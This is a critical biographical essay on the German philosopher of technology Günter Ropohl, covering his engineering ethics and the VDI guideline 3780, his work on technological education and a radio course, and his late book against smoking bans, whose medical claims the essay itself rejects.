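Labour law offered them some help. Doctors at a pharmaceutical company had refused to test a drug against radiation sickness because armies might use it in a nuclear war. The company dismissed them, but the Federal Labour Court upheld their right to refuse on grounds of conscience. The ruling protects an employee from dismissal only if the employer has other work to offer. It would not have helped the Congress Hall engineer, who had nothing to refuse because he objected to something his firm had failed to do. In 2009 Ropohl reported that legislators had only begun to consider some protection for people who alert the public. In 2023 Germany passed a general law to protect whistleblowers.

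Ropohl therefore concluded that people are responsible only as far as they have the power to act, and that no individual can answer for the effects of a whole system. The principle is sound, but his main example, the Congress Hall engineer, fits it badly. The engineer could have telephoned a newspaper, so he lacked protection more than power. A company or a legislature has to take over responsibility from individuals who have no power, but someone who could act and would be ruined for it needs protection instead.

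Ropohl proposed measures of both kinds without separating them. He appealed to the principle of subsidiarity, familiar from Catholic social teaching, under which higher levels of society must help when a task overburdens the individual. He wanted an ombudsman or ethics commission, a fund for engineers in financial trouble, and unconditional protection against dismissal for those who act on conscience. The VDI had promised in its ethical principles of 2002 to advise and protect engineers. Ropohl wrote that by 2008 the VDI, whose slogan was then *Sachen machen* ("making things"), had done nothing to keep that promise.

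### Preventing evils first

Ropohl also needed a rule for deciding which consequences matter most. He held that people must prevent evils in any case, but do not necessarily have to increase goods. This fits his view that engineers have no right to decide what is good for everyone, since people who disagree about how to live still mostly agree on evils to avoid, such as a collapsing roof. It also fits his view that nobody may impose a technical risk on others against their will, however large the benefit. In the volume marking Ropohl's sixty-fifth birthday, the philosopher Konrad Ott used this rule to derive recommendations for Germany's electricity supply and emissions trading. Ott added that the coal and energy lobby would prevent the government from following the rational course.

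Ropohl's rule is harder to apply when doing without a technology would also be an evil. Lenk made this point in Maring's volume, in reply to Albert Schweitzer's remark that nobody can answer for a technology that people cannot control. He argued that absolute safety is impossible and that giving up modern technology would be a catastrophe, for the food supply among other things. The rule works well against a new gadget that endangers bystanders, but it helps less with a power station, because closing it and running it may both do harm.

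Lenk put the prevention of harm into a longer order of priority, below inalienable moral rights and above benefits. This ranking is part of a list of twenty rules, which also places the public good above particular non-moral interests. He still counted the duties of a job as a genuine kind of responsibility, alongside legal responsibility, responsibility for one's actions and the moral responsibility that everyone has. But moral responsibility normally overrides the duties of a job, so he and Ropohl would usually reach the same verdict.

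They differed more over how much to expect from individuals. Lenk admired three engineers at BART, the San Francisco transit system, who warned their superiors and then a member of the board about faults in the automatic train control. BART dismissed them, and a train later crashed because the safety system failed. Years afterwards the electrical engineers' association gave each of them a certificate and 750 dollars. Lenk also called for institutions, since few people will follow a morality that turns them into martyrs. But his last rule leaves the individual to weigh all these responsibilities humanely in the particular situation. This is good advice for an engineer who has a decision to make, but Ropohl's analysis explains why many engineers never have one to make.

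Gräb-Schmidt (2002) made a more fundamental criticism from theology in *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente*, which examined Ropohl's ethics together with that of the philosopher Walther Christoph Zimmerli. The book, originally a habilitation thesis for the Protestant theological faculty at Tübingen, centres on the claim that every ethics rests on a particular understanding of human beings and their reality. Gräb-Schmidt defended this claim against philosophers who rely on discussion and fair procedures, and against utilitarians, whom she accused of levelling out the basic questions.

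Ropohl is open to this criticism. He left difficult cases to a discussion among everyone involved and affected, and his rule about evils presupposes some view of what harms a person. The same is true of the guideline, since one could hardly list "personal development" without an idea of what a person is. But an engineering association has members of many beliefs and none. They can agree to prevent burns and collapsing roofs without first agreeing on why human life matters, and the guideline depends on this limited kind of agreement.

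### How the guideline fared

Ropohl studied the guideline's reception in an essay for *Normative Technikbewertung*, a 1999 volume edited by Friedrich Rapp, and reached a broadly positive conclusion. He had helped write the guideline, and Grunwald complained that the book came almost entirely from the circle around the VDI committee. Grunwald added that Ropohl's essay was the only one with even a hint of an outside view.

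The book's case studies are better evidence of how engineers used the guideline, but they are not encouraging. Grunwald counted seven, only two of which referred to the guideline, and one of those was a theoretical comparison with indicators of sustainable development. He called the subtitle, which promised experiences with the guideline, a mislabelling, and wondered whether there had been no other experiences fit to present. Lenk and Maring reported that the federal research ministry and the minister had occasionally cited the guideline as relevant, although Lenk, like Ropohl, had worked on it. None of this shows that a company changed a product because of guideline 3780.

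The guideline remains in force, and DIN Media, which sells German technical rules, lists the September 2000 edition as current. It costs at least 120.60 euros, although it is meant for everyone affected by technology. The VDI has since recommended, in *Technik und Transformation im Dialog entwickeln*, that engineers talk early on with business, politics and civil society, partly because a lack of public acceptance often delays new technology. Ropohl, by contrast, wanted engineers to consider the public early because they might then find good reasons to abandon the project.

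## The Frankfurt chair and the case for technological education

From 1981 to 2004 Ropohl taught mostly future schoolteachers. His chair of general technology was in Frankfurt's department of *Arbeitslehre* (literally "the study of work"), a school subject that combines technology, business, household management and preparation for a job. He already knew the field from his work with the Hessian ministry of education in the 1970s.

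The post suited his theory well. A teacher of *Arbeitslehre* has to explain the sewing machine together with the person who works at it and the firm that sells the clothes, which is more or less what Ropohl meant by a socio-technical system. But German schools taught the subject mainly in their less academic branches and rarely in the *Gymnasium*, which prepares pupils for university, so many future lawyers, civil servants and politicians never took it. Ropohl wanted everyone to learn about technology, but his department could do little to reach the people who would later have the most say over it.

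Ropohl also directed courses at the Inter-University Centre in Dubrovnik, then in Yugoslavia, where scholars from both sides of the Cold War could meet. He did so from 1983 until 1991, the year the Yugoslav army laid siege to the city. He was a visiting professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology in New York State in 1988, and he held a visiting post at Stuttgart, where he had studied. The American philosopher Carl Mitcham, a friend he visited in the 1980s, edited or co-edited two of the volumes in which Ropohl's essays appeared in English.

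### A course on the radio

A *Funkkolleg* ("radio college") is a German form of distance teaching in which listeners follow a series of broadcasts and work through printed study units at home. Ropohl and Hubig planned one on technology assessment with five public broadcasters and an institute for distance learning in Tübingen. In 1993 Lenk and Ropohl published a second edition of their anthology *Technik und Ethik*, which they had revised for the course.

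Although Ropohl had little regard for Heidegger, his and Hubig's introductory letter in *Funkkolleg Technik* opens with a long passage in which Heidegger recommends saying yes and no to technical objects at once, using them while remaining free enough to let them go. Hubig and Ropohl asked how anyone could stay so calm about the climate, genetic engineering or the growing piles of waste. They conceded that the advice was less far-fetched than it seemed, because human beings have always lived with technology and have often felt threatened by it. But they doubted that people could simply leave technology alone or keep it at a distance, and they invited their listeners to try doing so.

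They gave two reasons why the old mixture of praise and complaint no longer sufficed. Developing a major technology now took so much money, energy and labour that choosing one meant giving up others. The damage also spread further and lasted longer. Smoke from an early ironworks harmed the neighbourhood, whereas nuclear power leaves dangerous waste for future generations and burning fossil fuels changes the climate of the whole earth. By the time people recognise such a decision as a mistake, they can hardly reverse it.

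The course's subtitle named three tasks: *einschätzen*, *beurteilen* and *bewerten*, roughly "estimate, judge, evaluate". Hubig and Ropohl explained the last two by comparison with a court, which decides whether a killing was murder, manslaughter or negligence and then passes sentence. Someone assessing a technology first estimates its consequences, then judges whether they count as a benefit, a tolerable risk or a danger nobody should have to bear, and finally asks what to do. A court can look up the penalty in a statute, but the law covers only a small part of how people design, buy and use technology, so the last step in assessing a technology usually depends on ethics.

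Of the twenty study units, the first three dealt with judging, the next three with ethics, the following eleven with estimating consequences, and the last three with politics, companies and public debate. Hubig and Ropohl put the units on judging before those on consequences because what people regard as a risk affects which consequences they look for.

Hubig and Ropohl wanted listeners to see that they already assess technology. According to the letter, purchases accounted for 68 per cent of the gross national product, and every buyer compares what is on offer with their needs. The two considered turning the course into a consumer guide, but thought this would not do justice to the problem.

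To explain why laypeople should have a say at all, Hubig and Ropohl turned to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates suggests that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor is competent. They called this half the truth. A layperson usually can't judge the doctor's skill, but the patient judges the cure, just as the people who live in a house judge the architect's work. Hubig and Ropohl concluded that experts should not dismiss the views of those affected as merely subjective. By then they were less concerned with C. P. Snow's division between the sciences and the humanities than with the gap between experts and everyone else. As a model for closing that gap, they mentioned panels of educated laypeople in many American states that examined the arguments of all sides on behalf of the public.

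The argument works well for houses and medical treatment, where the affected person eventually experiences the result, but less well for the technologies that made the course necessary. Nobody alive today can report whether a radioactive waste store will still be sealed in a thousand years, and the people it will affect can't take part in the discussion. Laypeople can still say which risks they are willing to leave to their descendants, but they have to trust someone else's estimate of how large those risks are.

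### Technological enlightenment

In *Technologische Aufklärung* ("technological enlightenment"), a collection of twelve essays published in 1991, Ropohl had already explained why he thought such teaching necessary. In his chapter summaries he described several crises. Technology had lost the public's confidence and faced what he called a crisis of legitimation. Existing technology had ecological deficits. A society organised around paid work was running short of paid work, because machines were replacing workers and growth had limits.

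Ropohl traced the crisis of legitimation to a process of mechanisation that had become independent of the people who were supposed to direct it. He believed that people make their own technology, and he thought this independence also had a human cause. Knowledge and practice had split into separate sectors. Engineering had modelled itself on the natural sciences, and technology and economics had drifted apart. Specialists in each sector practised what he called "analytical rationality", which breaks a problem into parts.

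A chemist can improve a pesticide, an agronomist can measure the harvest and an economist can calculate the farmer's profit, and all three can do excellent work while the pesticide kills the fish in the nearest river. In his 1999 paper, Ropohl wrote that "hardly anybody has a general understanding of the technical society", and he included specialists, engineers and social scientists among those who lack it.

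His remedy was "synthetic rationality", which recombines the pieces in both science and practice. He wanted to continue the modern age in a more enlightened form, not turn away from it, so he meant the word "enlightenment" in his title literally.

The eleventh chapter is about education. Ropohl wanted technological education to correct the one-sidedness of the humanist tradition in German secondary schools, which was built on languages, literature and history. The central topic was to be material culture, the things people make and use, and in particular how technology and the economy connect needs and work. He thought several existing ways of teaching the subject left out too much.

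A lesson on the washing machine, for instance, could begin with the motor and the pump. Under Ropohl's approach, it would also have to cover how people washed clothes before, who did the work, what the machine costs to buy and run, and whether households now wash more often because washing has become easier. Pupils would learn some mechanics and also see that someone could have designed the machine or the household differently.

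Ropohl wanted engineers to have this education too. He complained that the engineering sciences were "esoteric", closed to outsiders, and discussed interdisciplinary courses of study. He described the generalist as a "two-thirds expert", a more modest standard than the old ideal of the universally educated person but a more demanding one than the thin layer of general culture that Moser had rejected at Karlsruhe.

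Ropohl's case for teaching the subject is strong, but he asked a great deal of education if he expected it to end the crises. The engineer who warned his firm about the Berlin Congress Hall already knew what was wrong with the roof, so further education would not have helped him. Ropohl knew that money and power mattered, since another chapter of the same book deals with the dominance of economic action in industry. Education can help citizens recognise a bad decision and argue against it, but whether they can stop it depends on laws and institutions.

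### Whose crisis?

Alpsancar (2018), in *Technology assessment as diagnosis of time and theory*, also objects to the diagnosis itself. She argues that Ropohl derived technological enlightenment directly from the crises he saw around him, and that this diagnosis gave his theory its moral direction, but that he did not present the diagnosis as open to dispute. She concludes from his case that every theory of technology assessment reflects its period and the values held at the time, so its supporters should state and discuss their view of the age.

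Alpsancar is right that "crisis" is not a neutral description. Anyone who uses the word assumes that something valuable is in danger. If machines take over half the jobs in a factory, this is a disaster for someone who thinks people need employment, but could be good news for someone who thinks they mainly need an income and free time.

She is not right about everything in the book. In the chapter on work, Ropohl made the values explicit when he asked whether work was a curse or a blessing and considered replacing a right to work with a right to an income. He was less careful about the crisis of legitimation. Public distrust of technology might mean that people understood too little, as he thought, but it might also mean that they understood the risks and rejected them. His programme of education makes much more sense if the first explanation is correct.

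The objection does not refute technological enlightenment, because an idea can come from the anxieties of the 1980s and still be correct. If every theory of assessment has such an origin, Ropohl's is no worse than its rivals. The objection does weaken his claim that the VDI guideline merely recorded the values society recognised, since somebody had to decide which of those values mattered for technology. Others in the field shared Alpsancar's concern. In the same journal issue, Torgersen's *Die verborgene vierte Dimension* ("the hidden fourth dimension", 2018) proposed adding reflection on norms to the theory of technology assessment.

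Ropohl had come close to the subject in a long exchange with Grunwald. In 2007 Grunwald and colleagues made proposals for a theory of technology assessment. Ropohl published his reservations the same year, and Grunwald answered some of them in 2008. Ropohl (2009) continued the argument in *Technikverständnis und Gesellschaftsbild* ("Understanding of technology and image of society"). He evidently knew that the two were connected, though he examined his opponent's image of society more readily than his own.

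### Computers, meaning and goals

Ropohl applied the same concerns to information technology fairly early, in a 1986 essay in English, *Information Does Not Make Sense: The Relevance Gap in Information Technology and Its Social Dangers*. The main title is a pun on "make sense". A computer can deliver any amount of information, but somebody still has to work out what it means and whether it matters.

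He returned to the subject in "Human and 'Artificial' Intelligence", a chapter of the 1991 book. There he distinguished subjective from objective information and described what computers did as "analogous to intelligence". He thought that computers forced people into analytical rationality. This was a fair point about most software of the time, because a programmer had to break a task into explicit steps before a machine could perform it. A society that left more and more of its thinking to such machines might neglect questions that nobody could break into steps.

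The chapter is also political. Ropohl regarded information as a public good and warned of *Sinnbeherrschung*, control over meaning. He proposed teaching people to use computers competently and making the development of information technology more democratic. His theory helps explain the worry. If artefacts pass on patterns of behaviour, those who design a machine for handling information can also influence what its users consider important.

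Ropohl's model of action reserved goal-setting for people. In the 1999 paper he stated this limit on machines in passing, with the words "except for the goal-setting function of course". He gave no argument for the exception, and "of course" suggests he thought it needed none. Few readers at the time would have objected. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody chose that temperature, and office computers in the 1990s did not decide what letters to write.

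AI agents in 2026 set their own intermediate goals while carrying out a task someone gave them. Ropohl could have replied that a person still chose the task, but he would then have had to explain where carrying out a goal stops and setting one begins. His model has a single box for goal-setting and doesn't distinguish final from intermediate goals.

### The winding-up of a discipline

Ropohl became gloomier about his subject towards the end of his career. In July 2002 he gave an evening lecture at a conference on the philosophy of technology in Cottbus, in eastern Germany. The printed version is called *Gelegenheiten zur unauffälligen Abwicklung der Technikphilosophie*, or "opportunities for the inconspicuous winding-up of the philosophy of technology". *Abwicklung* is a word for liquidating a company, and after 1990 Germans also used it for the closure of East German university departments.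 In the lecture, Ropohl described the subject's position at German universities as bleak and expected it to get worse. The audience protested energetically, especially the younger philosophers.

Ropohl had already shown his impatience with academic philosophy in the 1999 paper, which distinguished a "philosophy of philosophy", which produces the "three-hundred-thirty-third interpretation of Aristotle and Hegel", from a "philosophy of the world", which draws on science and technology. If universities preferred the first kind, a philosopher who worked with engineers could expect little support from them.

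Two years later his former students Karafyllis and Tilmann Haar edited a Festschrift, a volume of essays in his honour, for his sixty-fifth birthday. They wrote in the preface that they wanted to show him that the philosophy of technology was on the move, as the title, *Technikphilosophie im Aufbruch*, declared. Gerhard Banse wrote about technical utopias in East Germany, and the philosopher Hans Heinz Holz continued a long discussion with Ropohl about systems theory and dialectics. Wolfgang König examined how Germans took to eating in Italian restaurants, a subject that suited Ropohl's fondness for good food.

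The volume only partly succeeds as a reply to the lecture. It contains some new topics, such as Karafyllis's biofacts, alongside many questions that had occupied Ropohl and his colleagues for decades. More importantly, Ropohl had complained about the subject's place in the universities, and essays showing that people still have ideas about technology are not evidence that a university will employ anyone to teach them.

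Ropohl retired in the year the Festschrift appeared but kept writing. He had published a "secular catechism" in 2003, followed in 2004 by a collection of essays on teaching work and technology and a small book of satires, limericks and aphorisms. For his seventy-fifth birthday in 2014, Karafyllis edited a second Festschrift, *Das Leben führen?* ("Leading One's Life?"), on the conduct of life as a subject between the philosophy of technology and the philosophy of life.

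### The society of concern

In the same year Ropohl published his most provocative book, *Besorgnisgesellschaft* ("society of concern"), subtitled "the background to the fight against tobacco". According to a bookseller's summary, Galaxus' *Society of concern*, the book argues that real dangers are lower than ever but concern about them has grown out of all proportion, and that a society that treats safety, health and the environment as its highest goods patronises people for their own benefit.

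He defended the book in *Bewachen, behüten und bewahren?* ("guard, shelter and preserve?"), a 2014 interview with his old university's newspaper, UniReport. He had written it in response to claims about the dangers of second-hand smoke. After many years in technology assessment he found these hard to believe, and he concluded that they were "completely unfounded alarmism". He thought the authorities justified smoking bans by the harm to others but really wanted to stop people smoking altogether. He accepted some protection for non-smokers, but said that smokers deserved decent places of their own instead of having to stand outside in all weathers, and that if he still worked at the university he could not even smoke in his own office.

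Ropohl saw the same attitude in compulsory helmets for cyclists, which Germany had discussed but not introduced for everyone, and in compulsory smoke detectors. A few hundred people a year died in fires at home, he said, and nobody knew how many of them a detector would save. He suggested that people who live safely become more afraid of losing what they have. He also suspected that a quasi-religious feeling of guilt lay behind the new prohibitions, but admitted that this was hard to prove.

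The interviewer, Dirk Frank, was friendly but unconvinced. He asked whether non-smokers might object to smoke simply because it bothered them, and whether talk of excluding smokers went too far. Ropohl stood by the word and even spoke of discrimination, citing a minority opinion in the Federal Constitutional Court. When Frank suggested that the book might reflect a particular generation's outlook, Ropohl conceded that it might. He had the impression that younger people valued freedom less than his own generation did.

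Ropohl was wrong on the medical question. Eight years earlier, the US Surgeon General had reviewed the research and concluded that second-hand smoke causes heart disease and lung cancer in non-smoking adults. His argument about smoke detectors is not much better, because not knowing how many lives a cheap device saves is no reason to think it saves none. A better case for the book would start from its concern for freedom, because a rule that protects only the people it restricts, such as a helmet law, needs a stronger justification than one that protects bystanders.

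Smoking in a shared room belongs with the second kind of rule, and here the book is hard to reconcile with Ropohl's own ethics. He had held that people must prevent evils before increasing goods, and that nobody may impose a technical risk on others against their will. A waiter in a smoky bar is a fairly clear case of someone exposed to such a risk. Ropohl could avoid that conclusion only by denying that the risk existed, so his argument depended on his being right to reject the medical evidence.

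The book also gives Alpsancar some unexpected support. In 1991 Ropohl thought society paid too little attention to the consequences of its technology, but by 2014 he thought it worried far too much about risks. The two complaints are compatible, since people can ignore large dangers while fussing over small ones. Both, however, rest on a judgement about how much risk a society should accept, and in the interview he came close to admitting that his age had influenced his judgement.

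Ropohl laughed when asked whether he would write a second volume on the fight against alcohol, and did not rule it out. He died on 28 January 2017, aged 77. Netzwerk Rauchen, a German smokers' association, announced his death on its website. In April 2018, Kornwachs remembered Ropohl in *Philosophie für Ingenieure* (Philosophy for Engineers) as a colleague who was always ready for a discussion and whose refreshing way of arguing had given Kornwachs new ideas.
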